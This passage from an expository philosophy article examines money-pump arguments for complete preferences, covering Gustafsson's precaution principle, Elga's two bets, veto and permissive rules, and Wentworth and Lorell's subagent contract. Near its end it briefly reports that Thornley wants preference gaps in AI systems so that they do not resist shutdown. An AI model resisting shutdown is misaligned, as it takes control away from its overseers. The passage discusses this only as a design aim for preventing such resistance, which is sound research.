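Gustafsson considers a different kind of exception. Some people find it impossible to compare existing with never having existed. For anyone with that gap, a slightly worse life could still be incomparable with never having existed, but there seems to be no slightly worse version of never existing. He replies that one can restrict expected utility theory, and the symmetry principle with it, to outcomes that an agent could face in its own decisions. Nobody chooses between existing and never having existed, so the case falls outside the argument. The argument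 still covers most of the gaps that philosophers care about, such as those between careers or holidays, because they involve options that a person can face and that can get slightly worse.

### Agents that know what they will choose

Precaution is harder to justify for an agent that is sure what it will do. Suppose the agent in the single-souring pump knows that it always settles gaps in favor of B options. (Teddy Seidenfeld and Wlodek Rabinowicz both discussed such tie-breaking rules in 2000.) It is then certain that if it accepts the first trade, it will keep B and not pay the fee. Since it does not prefer A to B, it seems to have nothing to guard against.

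Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes it will choose, so its premises should be as plausible for an agent that is certain of its choices as for one that is not. He suspects that the objection draws its appeal from a different idea, that an agent certain to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. If so, taking A− at node 2 would be irrational, and the derivation would fail at its fourth step. But that idea conflicts with decision-tree separability. At node 2 the agent has no preference between A− and B, and its earlier expectation about what it would choose does not give it one. Gustafsson therefore treats the objection as a challenge to separability, which he defends separately.

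One can still press the objection without challenging separability. The Irrationality of Single Sourings requires the agent to know the decision tree, but not how it will choose. Suppose an agent has settled gaps in favor of B options thousands of times and has excellent grounds for expecting to do so again. It accepts the first trade and then unexpectedly takes A−. Gustafsson's premises imply that the sequence is irrational and that the fault lies in the first choice. But that choice was sensible given everything the agent had reason to believe. The agent mispredicted its own behavior, and a mistaken prediction based on good evidence is not usually irrational.

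A critic could therefore accept the Irrationality of Single Sourings only for agents that have no good grounds for predicting their later choice. The principle would then require precaution from an agent that might do anything at node 2, but not from one with a reliable habit. In the four-node pump, an agent that reliably refuses any offer it does not strictly prefer to what it holds can be certain, at node 1, that refusing will leave it with A. It prefers A to A−, so it should refuse. Gustafsson must hold that such an agent would be irrational to refuse B at node 3, because taking B− at node 4 would not be irrational, even though the agent is certain that it would not take B−.

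### Making the harmless choice later

The complaint does not depend on the agent being certain what it will do at node 4. Even an agent that has no idea controls its choice there and can take A without paying anything. It therefore seems to have no reason to pay at node 1 to avoid a mistake it can avoid for free at node 4.

On Gustafsson's view, the agent would not be making a mistake by taking B− at node 4. A and B− are the only options left, the agent prefers neither to the other, and by separability it does not matter that B was available one step earlier. At node 3, the agent can secure B immediately or hope to take A later, but being rational does not guarantee that it will take A. Similarly, at node 1 the agent can secure A− but cannot be sure of avoiding A−− if it continues.

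This reply explains why the worse outcome remains possible, but not why that possibility alone should settle the matter. To see how much weight precaution gives it, suppose the agent treats its choice at node 4 as a coin toss and compares options by their average scores on each scale. Going on from node 3 then has average scores of 11.5 and 7.5, compared with 14 and 6 for B. The agent still has a gap between the two, so its own preferences between lotteries allow it to go on. It would prefer to take B at node 3 only if the chance of ending up with B− were above 80 percent.

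There is also a gap at node 1. If the agent expects to toss a coin between A−− and B at node 2, going on has average scores of 11 and 7, while A− has 9 and 9. The agent would prefer to pay the fee only if the chance of ending up with A−− were above five in six. Precaution, by contrast, requires the agent to pay even if that chance is one in a million.

If the agent were *indifferent* between A and B, any chance of getting B− would be a good reason to take B at node 3. Cases like this may explain some of precaution's appeal, but the agent here has a preferential gap between A and B rather than indifference.

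Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, dominance backward induction, when he argues for transitivity, the requirement that anyone who weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Under this rule, it is irrational to choose one option over another only if every allowed outcome of the second is at least as good as every allowed outcome of the first, and some allowed outcome of the first is worse than some allowed outcome of the second. The rule is equivalent to precautionary backward induction for an agent with complete preferences, but the two can differ when preferences are incomplete. At node 3, dominance backward induction would require B only if B were at least as good as both A and B−, and the agent does not regard B as at least as good as A. At node 1, it would require A− only if A− were at least as good as B, and the agent does not regard it as such. Dominance backward induction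 therefore never forces the agent to pay.

Precaution therefore rests more on Gustafsson's derivation than on its intuitive appeal, and the derivation has an odd result in the running example. Precaution requires the undecided agent to pay a fee by accepting A− at node 1, though the agent would refuse that offer however it resolved its indecision. If it settled on the first scale, it would refuse the first two offers and accept B. If it settled on the second, it would refuse all four and keep A. If it settled on any weighted average of the two, it would still refuse A−, because going on would lead to whichever of A and B it then ranked higher, or to either if they tied. Gustafsson can take this as a reason for the agent to make up its mind, while his critics can take it as a reason to doubt that an undecided agent has to pay.

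## Gaps from imprecise beliefs and a pair of bets

The agent in the two-scale example has gaps because it has not settled what it values, but an agent with settled values can also have gaps if its beliefs are unsettled. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence does not favor 54 percent over 18 or 91 percent as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Many philosophers think the right response is a range of probabilities, such as 10 to 80 percent. More computing power would not narrow the range, because the evidence is too unspecific.

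The usual model of imprecise beliefs is a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. An agent who prefers one bet to another only when every member does will have a preference gap whenever the members disagree about which bet is better.

Let H be the claim that the next object is toothpaste. Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If the probability of H is p, the expected value of bet 1 is 15 − 25p dollars and that of bet 2 is 25p − 10. At the two ends of the range, this gives:

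| What the agent accepts | Expected value if p = 0.1 | Expected value if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Bet 1 only | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet 2 only | −7.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The two columns work like the two scales. An option that is better at both ends of the range is better throughout, so there is no need to check the values in between. The agent prefers both bets to neither, and the other five pairs are gaps. The gaps also pass the sweetening test. If bet 1 pays a dollar more whatever happens, its values rise to 13.5 and −4, and the agent still has no preference between accepting and refusing it.

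### Refusing a certain five dollars

A bookmaker tells the agent that it will offer bet 1, immediately followed by bet 2. The agent knows that its beliefs about H will not change in between.

```
Node 1 -- accept bet 1 --> Node 2 -- accept bet 2 --> both bets   (5, 5)
  |                          |
  |                          +------ refuse --------> bet 1 only  (12.5, -5)
  |
  +------ refuse --------> Node 3 -- accept bet 2 --> bet 2 only  (-7.5, 10)
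                             |
                             +------ refuse --------> neither     (0, 0)
```

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of the bets. It need not accept both, since someone who is nearly certain of H would rather have bet 2 alone. But an agent that refuses both gets nothing when it could have had $5 for certain. An agent with a precise probability p for H never refuses both. It accepts bet 1 if p is below 60 percent and bet 2 if p is above 40 percent, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

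An agent whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 percent has a gap between accepting and refusing each bet when considered separately. If either choice is rational each time, the agent may refuse both bets.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that this reasoning values each bet in isolation, although the agent knows about both. But the problem remains even if the agent takes the other bet into account. Suppose the agent expects to decide on bet 2 by tossing a coin, whatever it does about bet 1. Accepting bet 1 then has expected values of 8.75 and 0 at the two ends of the range, and refusing it has −3.75 and 5. Accepting is better at one end and worse at the other, so there is still a gap, and the agent may refuse bet 1 and then refuse bet 2.

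Isaac Levi, one of the main defenders of imprecise probabilities, accepted this result. He held that an agent need not base two separate decisions on the same probability. Elga finds this implausible but admits that he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine such an agent vividly.

The premise is about sequences of choices, like the principles behind the money pumps. It does not follow from the rule against choosing a dominated option, one that is worse than another however things turn out. As Chandler points out, the agent never faces a choice between accepting both bets and refusing both. At node 1 it chooses between two branches, and at node 3 the $5 is no longer available.

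### Four ways to forbid the double refusal

A defender of imprecise probabilities who agrees that refusing both bets is irrational needs a rule that forbids it. Elga considers four kinds of rule and rejects them all.

One kind turns the range into exact betting odds. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with a range of 10 to 80 percent bets as if its probability were 45 percent. Bet 1 is then worth $3.75 and bet 2 is worth $1.25, so the agent accepts both. But the agent must also value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact probability, it is odd that it should support an exact price. (In his 2012 errata, Elga adds a point from Sarah Moss, that an agent following the midpoint rule can bet in ways that match no precise probability at all.)

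Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's beliefs. Refusing bet 1 makes sense only if H has a probability of at least 60 percent, so refusing it narrows the agent's range to 60 to 80 percent, and the agent will then accept bet 2. Elga objects that this makes beliefs depend on choices that provide no evidence for them. For example, someone unsure about the weather could become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

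The agent might instead keep its beliefs but plan, when it refuses bet 1, to accept bet 2, and then carry out the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet 1 and now faces bet 2. In another, bet 2 is the only bet anyone offers her. Her beliefs about H and the possible payoffs are the same in both. Under the planning proposal she may refuse bet 2 in the second situation but not in the first, and Elga thinks that rationality cannot treat the two differently. Sally would have a reason to keep her plan if breaking it bothered her, but by assumption it does not. Elga compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

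The last proposal is that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga replies that this still treats Sally's two situations differently, because refusing bet 2 would complete an irrational sequence in one and not in the other. A defender can answer that the same choices about bet 2 are permissible in both situations, and that only the verdict on Sally's whole conduct differs. This returns to the dispute over Rational Decomposition, which Sally's case does not settle.

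### Judging bets by their worst case

In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend a rule that Elga at first thought would permit refusing both bets. Under this rule, often called maximin, the agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in the range, then chooses the option where that value is highest.

Taken separately, both bets fail this test, because refusing is worth 0 and the lowest expected value is −5 for bet 1 and −7.5 for bet 2. But an agent that knows it follows maximin can work backwards. If it has accepted bet 1, it will accept bet 2, because the two together guarantee 5, while bet 1 alone has a lowest expected value of −5. If it has refused bet 1, it will also refuse bet 2, because 0 is better than −7.5. Its first choice is therefore between a guaranteed 5 and a guaranteed 0, so it accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities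 should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his argument, and says that Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points on him long before.

Maximin also treats Sally's two situations alike, requiring her to refuse bet 2 in both. It requires her to accept bet 2 only if she already holds bet 1, and holding bet 1 changes her payoffs.

Chandler proves a more general result. In addition to Elga's premise, he assumes that the agent is sure it will choose rationally later, knows its own beliefs, is sure they will not change, and remembers its first choice. Under these conditions, an agent that follows maximin never refuses both bets, whatever its range of probabilities. Several more permissive rules still allow an agent to refuse both. One is maximality, which is the rule followed by the agents with gaps in the earlier money pumps, so Chandler's result does not help them.

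Maximin does not help them either, because it ranks all options by a single number, their lowest expected value, and so leaves no gaps. A maximin agent considering bet 1 on its own strictly prefers to refuse it. Sahlin and Weirich's reply may defend imprecise beliefs against Elga's argument, but the preferences it relies on are complete.

Elga notes that the rule also sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet wins $15 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. Its expected value is $2.50, so the agent would accept it. Suppose someone then offers to tell the agent, before it decides, whether the coin "matches" H, meaning that either the coin landed heads and H is true, or it landed tails and H is false. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the probability of H, which ranges from 10 to 80 percent. If they don't match, it ranges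 from 20 to 90 percent. The bet's lowest expected value is −$7.50 in the first case and −$5 in the second, so the agent would refuse it either way. Since the agent can foresee this, it would pay up to $2.50 not to be told.

Maximin agents also prefer a bet on a fair coin to a bet on H, and to a bet against H. In 2026, Elga and Gustafsson published a money pump against agents whose preferences are complete and follow this pattern. So escaping the two bets doesn't make a maximin agent safe from exploitation.

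### Choices the agent cannot predict

The maximin reply assumes that the agent knows at node 1 what it will do about bet 2. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that people with imprecise beliefs usually lack this knowledge. Suppose you can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. You might buy it, but you could easily have declined with the same evidence and preferences. She compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. You can give an answer, but you could have given the other one in a different mood.

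Mahtani takes such instability to be typical of imprecise belief, and she thinks a good account of rational choice should leave room for it. Maximin, applied literally, leaves no room because it fixes the choice except where there is a tie. The same objection applies to other rules that use the range to determine a definite choice, and to the narrowing proposal. On that proposal, a person's first choice narrows their beliefs, but if a bookmaker lost the betting slips and repeated its offers five minutes later, the person might well choose differently. Mahtani concludes that only the planning and sequence proposals are serious contenders, provided that they apply to special cases like the two bets and not to every series of choices.

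A maximin theorist could reply that the rule describes how people *ought* to choose, and that their wavering shows only that they fall short of it. Mahtani anticipates a similar reply. She says that ordinary sensible people would never refuse both bets, and that we don't need a technical notion of rationality to see that doing so would be stupid. An explanation that applies only to ideal agents leaves this unexplained. She makes the same point against Elga. If being rational in the everyday sense requires precise probabilities and stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational. That is a real problem, but it doesn't show that the maximin reply fails for an agent that follows the rule and knows that it does. Mahtani herself allows that someone could adopt an arbitrary policy for unsettled cases and so bet predictably.

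Moss defends the double refusal in some similar cases. As Mahtani reports her view, refusing both bets need not be irrational if the agent changes its mind in between, typically after much time or effort. Mahtani agrees, but Elga's bookmaker makes the offers in quick succession to rule this out.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that treating imprecise belief as a case of vagueness can evade Elga's argument. One way to develop this idea uses a common account of vagueness, on which a claim is definitely true if it is true on every way of making its vague terms precise. On every precise probability between 10 and 80 percent, at least one of the bets is worth taking, so an agent that refuses both has definitely made a mistake. But it is not definite which refusal was the mistake. If the probability is below 40 percent, the mistake was refusing bet 1, and if it is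 above 60 percent, the mistake was refusing bet 2.

This version fits Rational Decomposition, since at least one of the choices is definitely wrong. It also treats Sally's two situations alike, because in both it is indefinite whether she should accept bet 2. But it gives her no guidance when she has to decide, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks a requirement of rationality must be able to guide the agent at some particular moment.

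### A missed gain compared with a paid fee

An agent that refuses both of Elga's bets ends up with what it had at the start, whereas in the single-souring pump an exploiter can end up with the agent's money. Elga compares the two bets to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, except that his bets guarantee a gain.

This difference is decisive under Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, because an agent who refuses both bets turns down every offer, which never violates the principle. It also matters for predicting what will happen to agents with gaps, because exploiters have a reason to run money pumps, but a bookmaker has little reason to offer bets that let the customer take $5 for certain.

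The difference seems to matter little, though, for judging whether the agent is rational. Suppose the agent starts with both bets, and the bookmaker offers to cancel first bet 1 and then bet 2, each for free. The choices lead to the same four results as before, with the same expected values. An agent with gaps may accept both cancellations and so lose a certain $5 to the bookmaker. Someone who thinks this agent is irrational, but not the one that refuses both bets, has to explain why the starting point matters so much. Gustafsson limits his principle partly because of cases with an infinite series of trades, but those cases give no reason to excuse a missed gain after only two offers.

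The problem also arises without uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the two-scale example holds A and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A+. It has no preference between A and B, so it may refuse the first swap. Refusing the first offer was the cautious choice in the single-souring pump, but here it leaves the agent with A when it could have had A+. A similar challenge therefore arises for gaps in what an agent values, although Elga's conclusion is only about probabilities.

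Vasco Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), a forum post that shares its title with the paper it discusses, cites Elga's conclusion against the view that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to another, which Grilo describes as relying on imprecise probabilities. Precise probabilities would remove the gaps that come from imprecise beliefs, but an altruist could still have gaps between outcomes that are hard to compare in value.

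Like the single-souring pump, Elga's case also doesn't force the agent into the worse outcome, since the agent can always accept a bet. Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction requires it to accept bet 1. Refusing bet 1 might leave the agent with neither bet, which is worse than having both, and no possible result of accepting is worse than any possible result of refusing. A defender of imprecise probabilities could therefore use this rule to forbid refusing both bets, without appealing to plans or changes in belief. But the same rule makes an agent with gaps pay the fee in the Precaution Money Pump. Anyone who rejects the rule to avoid paying must forbid the double refusal in some other way or agree with Levi that it can be rational.

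## Myopic choice, which judges each trade alone

A myopic chooser judges each choice as if it were the last. This settles nearly every trade for an agent with complete preferences, because it usually prefers either what it holds or what it would get. An agent with incomplete preferences often prefers neither, so it also needs a policy for those trades. One simple policy is the permissive rule, under which the agent accepts any trade unless it prefers what it already has. Another is the veto rule, under which it accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get.

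Under the permissive rule, the agent makes both trades in the single-souring pump and ends up with A− (9, 9), which is worse than the A it started with. The exploiter can then continue, because the agent will also trade A− for B− (13, 5) and B− for A−− (8, 8), losing a point on each scale with every two trades. Twenty trades would bring it from A down to zero on both scales. An agent that tosses a coin at each node might avoid this loss, but an agent that follows the permissive rule always incurs it.

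An agent that follows the veto rule refuses the first offer and keeps A. The rule also protects it against other money pumps. The agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has, so if its strict preferences are transitive, it ends up with either what it started with or something it strictly prefers to that. It doesn't need to know which further offers, if any, are coming.

### Staying with the status quo

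Economists have worked with versions of the veto rule since the 1980s. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added an "inertia assumption", that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. He wanted to capture Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. In Bewley's theory, an agent that considers a range of probabilities keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better on all of them. According to *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, the inertia assumption is meant to prevent agents with incomplete preferences from making a series of mutually inconsistent decisions.

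Inertia needs its own defense, because a preference gap gives the agent no more reason to stay than to move. In the published version of his paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley's central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and he offers three versions of the assumption.

Elga's two bets show that inertia prevents an agent from losing a sure gain but not from missing one. An agent that starts with neither bet has a preference gap between accepting and refusing each one, so it refuses both and misses a certain $5. If it starts with both bets and the bookmaker offers to cancel them, it refuses both cancellations and keeps the $5.

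The rule may also describe how people behave. People often keep what they have, even when they would have kept the alternative had they started with it. Behavioral economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with what the person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this assumption makes many claims about preferences untestable and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He explains the same behavior with preferences that are incomplete but never change. On his account, keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest, so we have no reason to expect people to stop doing so over time.

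Suppose someone values a mug at $14 on one scale and $6 on another, and follows the veto rule. They will pay up to $6 to get the mug, but once they have it they will not sell it for less than $14. Experimenters find a similar gap between buying and selling prices, which is usually considered an error. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, instead counts it among the consequences of rationality, along with loss aversion and the endowment effect (the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it). *Choices without preferences*, a psychology article, also uses incomplete preferences to explain the endowment effect, and extends the analysis to the sunk cost effect.

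Choices made this way can look circular. In the numerical example, an agent that holds A− keeps it when offered B, and an agent that holds B keeps it when offered A, yet an agent that holds A− trades it for A when offered. Preferences inferred from these choices alone would violate transitivity. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) takes its title from this kind of pattern. The pattern does no harm, because the agent never trades its way around the circle. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, likewise suggests that rational agents who regard some options as incommensurate will reasonably use status quo maintenance as a heuristic, as part of his reply to philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive.

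The AI researcher John Wentworth reached the veto rule in a different way. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes an agent that likes pepperoni or mushroom pizza more than plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best, but will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. He interprets "no preference" here as a wish to keep whatever one has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the trades were free.

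One could still give such an agent a single ranking that respects every preference it does have. The six options in the numerical example allow fifteen such rankings without ties, one for each way of interleaving the two B options with the four A options. Wentworth objects that any such ranking treats the missing preference as merely unknown. He instead models the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that makes a change only when all of them agree. Such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. The agent in the numerical example needs only two subagents, one for each scale.

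Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders agree to a deal only if it makes none of them worse off, and they never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves. The market's later choices therefore depend on which traders have become rich along the way, and no single utility function describes them. In 2019 Wentworth thought that a market, or any other committee of this kind, could not be exploited and did not waste resources. The claim about exploitation holds up better than the claim about waste.

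### The single-sweetening pump

*There are no coherence theorems* grants that Wentworth's rule is immune to the single-souring pump. But Thornley's post also describes a case where the rule does worse, in which the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+.

```
Node 1 -- refuse --> A   (10, 10)
  |
accept
  |
Node 2 -- refuse --> B   (14, 6)
  |
accept
  |
  +----------------> A+  (11, 11)
```

An agent that follows the veto rule refuses at node 1, because it does not prefer B to A. It ends up with A, though two trades would have given it A+, which it strictly prefers. Knowing about the second offer makes no difference, since the rule applies only to the trade at hand. The veto rule requires this refusal, whereas maximality only permits it.

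The permissive rule does well in this tree for the same reason that it fails in the other one.

| Rule | Single-souring pump | Single-sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | A− | A+ |
| Veto | A | A |

An exploiter has no obvious reason to run the single-sweetening pump, since it makes the agent better off. It counts as a pump only because the agent may end up with something worse than it could have had.

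It is also unclear whether gaps in the agent's preferences cause the missed gain. Suppose the agent holds A, may swap it for A−, and may then swap A− for A+. A myopic agent with complete preferences would also refuse the first trade and miss A+, and nobody would conclude that preferring A to A− is irrational. An argument for completeness based on the missed gain must show that the agent would do better by completing its preferences.

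### A contract between two pizza eaters

Wentworth and David Lorell tried to show this in *Why Not Subagents?* in 2023, after Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that his earlier view was wrong. (*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* retells a conversation with Wentworth from that dispute.) In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

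| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David receive, say, three offers, each to replace whatever pizza they have with a randomly chosen one. Either can veto a trade. John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the two blocked trades together would have left both better off.

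Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moves from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they now have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But the contract might be a bad deal for one of them. If chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni come up much more often than chances to move from mushroom to anchovy, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little in return. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each veto lapses when the contract is signed. They set the two probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

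Suppose, for example, that John and David start with cheese and that each of the three offers is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If both vetoes were certain to lapse, the chance of anchovy would fall from 16.8 to 15.2 percent. If only John's lapsed, it would rise to 22.4 percent. It would stay at 16.8 percent if John's veto were certain to lapse and David's had a seven in nine chance of lapsing.

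| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The only net change is that 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 0.048 in expected utility.

The contract improves only the probabilities, though. In this setup, no sequence of offers that would end in mushroom without the contract ends in pepperoni with it, because the pair already accept pepperoni whenever they hold mushroom. The contract changes some outcomes from mushroom to anchovy and others from anchovy to pepperoni, and each change makes one member of the pair worse off. An agent that compares lotteries by their expected scores on both scales would still strictly prefer to sign.

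### From the contract to completeness

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example to any system with finitely many possible states that moves to a new state exactly when it prefers that state to its current one. They claim that a procedure, possibly a random one, can complete the system's preferences so that the only net effect is to shift probability from less-preferred to more-preferred states. The important case is what they call strong incompleteness, where the system prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and some third state. This describes A+, A and B, as well as any gap that remains after a sweetening or a souring, so strong incompleteness covers all the gaps that the money-pump arguments are about.

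The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the preferences are strongly incomplete, as with mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Add a preference for anchovy over mushroom with one probability, and a preference for pepperoni over anchovy with another. Raising the first probability makes anchovy more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Set both to one. If anchovy is now rarer than it was originally, lower the second probability until it is exactly as common as before. If it is more common, lower the first. Since the frequency changes continuously, some value must work. Some probability has then moved from mushroom to pepperoni.
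2. Suppose instead that the preferences are not strongly incomplete. Put each state in a set of its own, and keep merging any two sets that have no preferences between their members. When no more merging is possible, there is at least one preference between any two sets. A missing preference elsewhere between the two sets would create strong incompleteness, so every state in one set must be preferred to every state in the other. The sets therefore form a ranking, and numbering them from the bottom gives a utility function.
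3. A system with strongly incomplete preferences can gain by signing a contract or committing itself in advance. Only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable, and by the second step, a utility function describes those.

The second step is the familiar point that a gap is just indifference if any small change would break it. The third step is the inference that the system will adopt a better arrangement because one exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that this inference could fail if the subagents cannot agree on how to divide the gains.

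### Short-sighted traders with long-sighted contracts

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and acknowledge its weak points. The most important is what they call inconsistent myopia. John and David ignore later offers whenever they trade, but they think ahead when they sign the contract. It is odd that they can foresee the offers well enough to negotiate over them but ignore the later ones as soon as the first arrives.

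They suggest two ways around this. A designer, evolution, or the training process of an AI system could shape an agent's preferences in advance, so that the agent can trade myopically. Or the subagents could look ahead themselves and judge each pizza by what they can expect to trade it for. If vegetarians are keen to swap sausage for mushroom, a mushroom pizza has trading value beyond its taste. But such values change as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract would have to fix a policy rather than a ranking of toppings. The argument also assumes that John and David agree on how likely the various offers are. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they could perhaps make up for this with bets or insurance.

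Comments on *Why Not Subagents?* raised further problems. The proof does not cover cases where one of the trades has no chance of occurring, since adding a preference then changes nothing. One commenter also argued that trades must be reversible and come up repeatedly. For example, two people who each want to live will not give up their vetoes over who dies. The proof itself requires only that each trade have a positive probability, but the gain it establishes is an average, which does little for whoever loses in a choice that happens once.

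Thornley's reply in the same comments is more damaging. He accepts that the veto rule leaves agents with less than they could have had, but points out that an agent with gaps does not have to follow that rule. An agent that looks ahead in the single-sweetening pump can see that A+ is available and make both trades while keeping its gaps, so closing them would gain it nothing there.

The defender of the contract therefore faces a dilemma. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, and a myopic agent doesn't notice the loss, so it gets no reason from it to change them. Thornley compares the myopic agent to someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket, without knowing it would have won. He accepts that there is a real result when the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted. But that result is about what designers might do, and a designer may have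 reasons to want gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley himself wants them in AI systems so that the systems don't resist shutdown.

Even a designer may gain nothing by closing a gap in a myopic agent's preferences. Thornley imagines two schemes that begin with the same choice between A and B. In one, choosing B leads to a further offer of A+. In the other, choosing A leads to a further offer of B+. Suppose the schemes are equally likely and the agent picks A with probability p. It then misses an improved version of the option it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the A+ scheme has a probability of 60 percent, a designer can reduce the risk to 40 percent by making the agent prefer B and so always choose it. Reducing the risk further requires an agent that looks ahead.

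### The price of a guaranteed floor

The veto rule guarantees that an agent will never trade its way to something worse than what it started with. This is valuable to an agent that is surrounded by exploiters or cannot predict what offers it will get. But the guarantee is weak if the agent starts with a poor option, and it doesn't protect an agent that starts with nothing. In the dual-souring pump, for example, the rule gives no guidance to an agent that does not yet hold any of the four options, so the agent may end up with A− or B−.

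How much an agent loses by following the rule depends on how often it must trade across a gap to reach a gain. Wentworth replied to Thornley that even an agent that looks ahead often won't know which trades it will be able to make, and that small decision trees leave this problem out. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. In the single-sweetening pump, suppose the second offer comes with probability x and the agent would accept it. Swapping A for B then has average scores of 14 − 3x and 6 + 5x. If x is 0.5, these are 12.5 and 8.5, so the agent still has a gap between swapping and keeping A, and may keep A. It prefers to swap once x exceeds 0.8. Under the veto rule, it would keep A even if the second offer were certain.

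## Sophisticated choice, which predicts one's own later choices

The veto rule ignores every offer except the current one. Under sophisticated choice, the standard approach in the theory of dynamic choice, the agent looks ahead by backward induction:

1. At each of the last nodes in the tree, work out which option the agent would take.
2. Replace each of these nodes with that option, which makes the tree one choice shorter.
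3. Repeat until only the first node is left, then choose there.

In the single-souring pump, an agent that weights the two scales equally predicts that it would choose B at node 2, because it prefers B to A−. Its first choice is therefore between A and B, which it ranks equally.

If the agent has not settled on any weights, backward induction cannot continue past node 2, because the agent might take either A− or B and so no single option can replace the node. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) notes that the method is undefined at such points, and also where two options are equally good. When options are equally good, the agent can put in either one, because they compare in the same way with everything else in the tree. At a gap, the replacement affects the first choice. If B replaces node 2, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing the first trade,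 but if A− replaces it, the agent must refuse.

### Giving probabilities to a later choice

The agent could treat its own later choice as a chance event. If it thinks it is equally likely to take A− or B, accepting the first trade gives average scores of 11.5 and 7.5, compared with 10 and 10 for A. It has no preference between these, so it may accept, and it may then take A−.

More generally, if the agent would take B with probability q, accepting has average scores of 9 + 5q and 9 − 3q. The second average is always below 10, so the agent never prefers to accept. The first is below 10 only if q is below 0.2, so the agent prefers to refuse only if it thinks it is more than 80 percent likely to take A−. In the dual-souring pump, if the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either option at the later choice, both branches average 11.5 and 7.5, so it is indifferent between them.

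It is also unclear where the probabilities would come from, since the agent's preferences give it no reason to expect one choice over the other. The agent might have only a range of probabilities for taking B, such as 10 to 90 percent. Accepting is then worse than A on both scales at the low end of the range but not at the high end, so the agent still has no preference at node 1.

### Relying on a habit

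An agent that knows how it habitually settles preferential gaps can make a definite prediction about its later choices. The tie-breaking rules that Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz discussed in 2000 could serve as such a habit. Whether this protects the agent from money pumps depends on which rule it follows.

| Habit at a gap | Result in the single-souring pump | Result in the dual-souring pump |
|---|---|---|
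| Take the B option | B | B |
| Take the A option | A | A |
| Take the soured option, if there is one | A | A− or B− |

An agent that always takes the A option, for example, would take A− at node 2 of the single-souring pump. It foresees this and refuses the first trade. In the dual-souring pump, it would take A− on one branch and A on the other, so it chooses the branch that leads to A.

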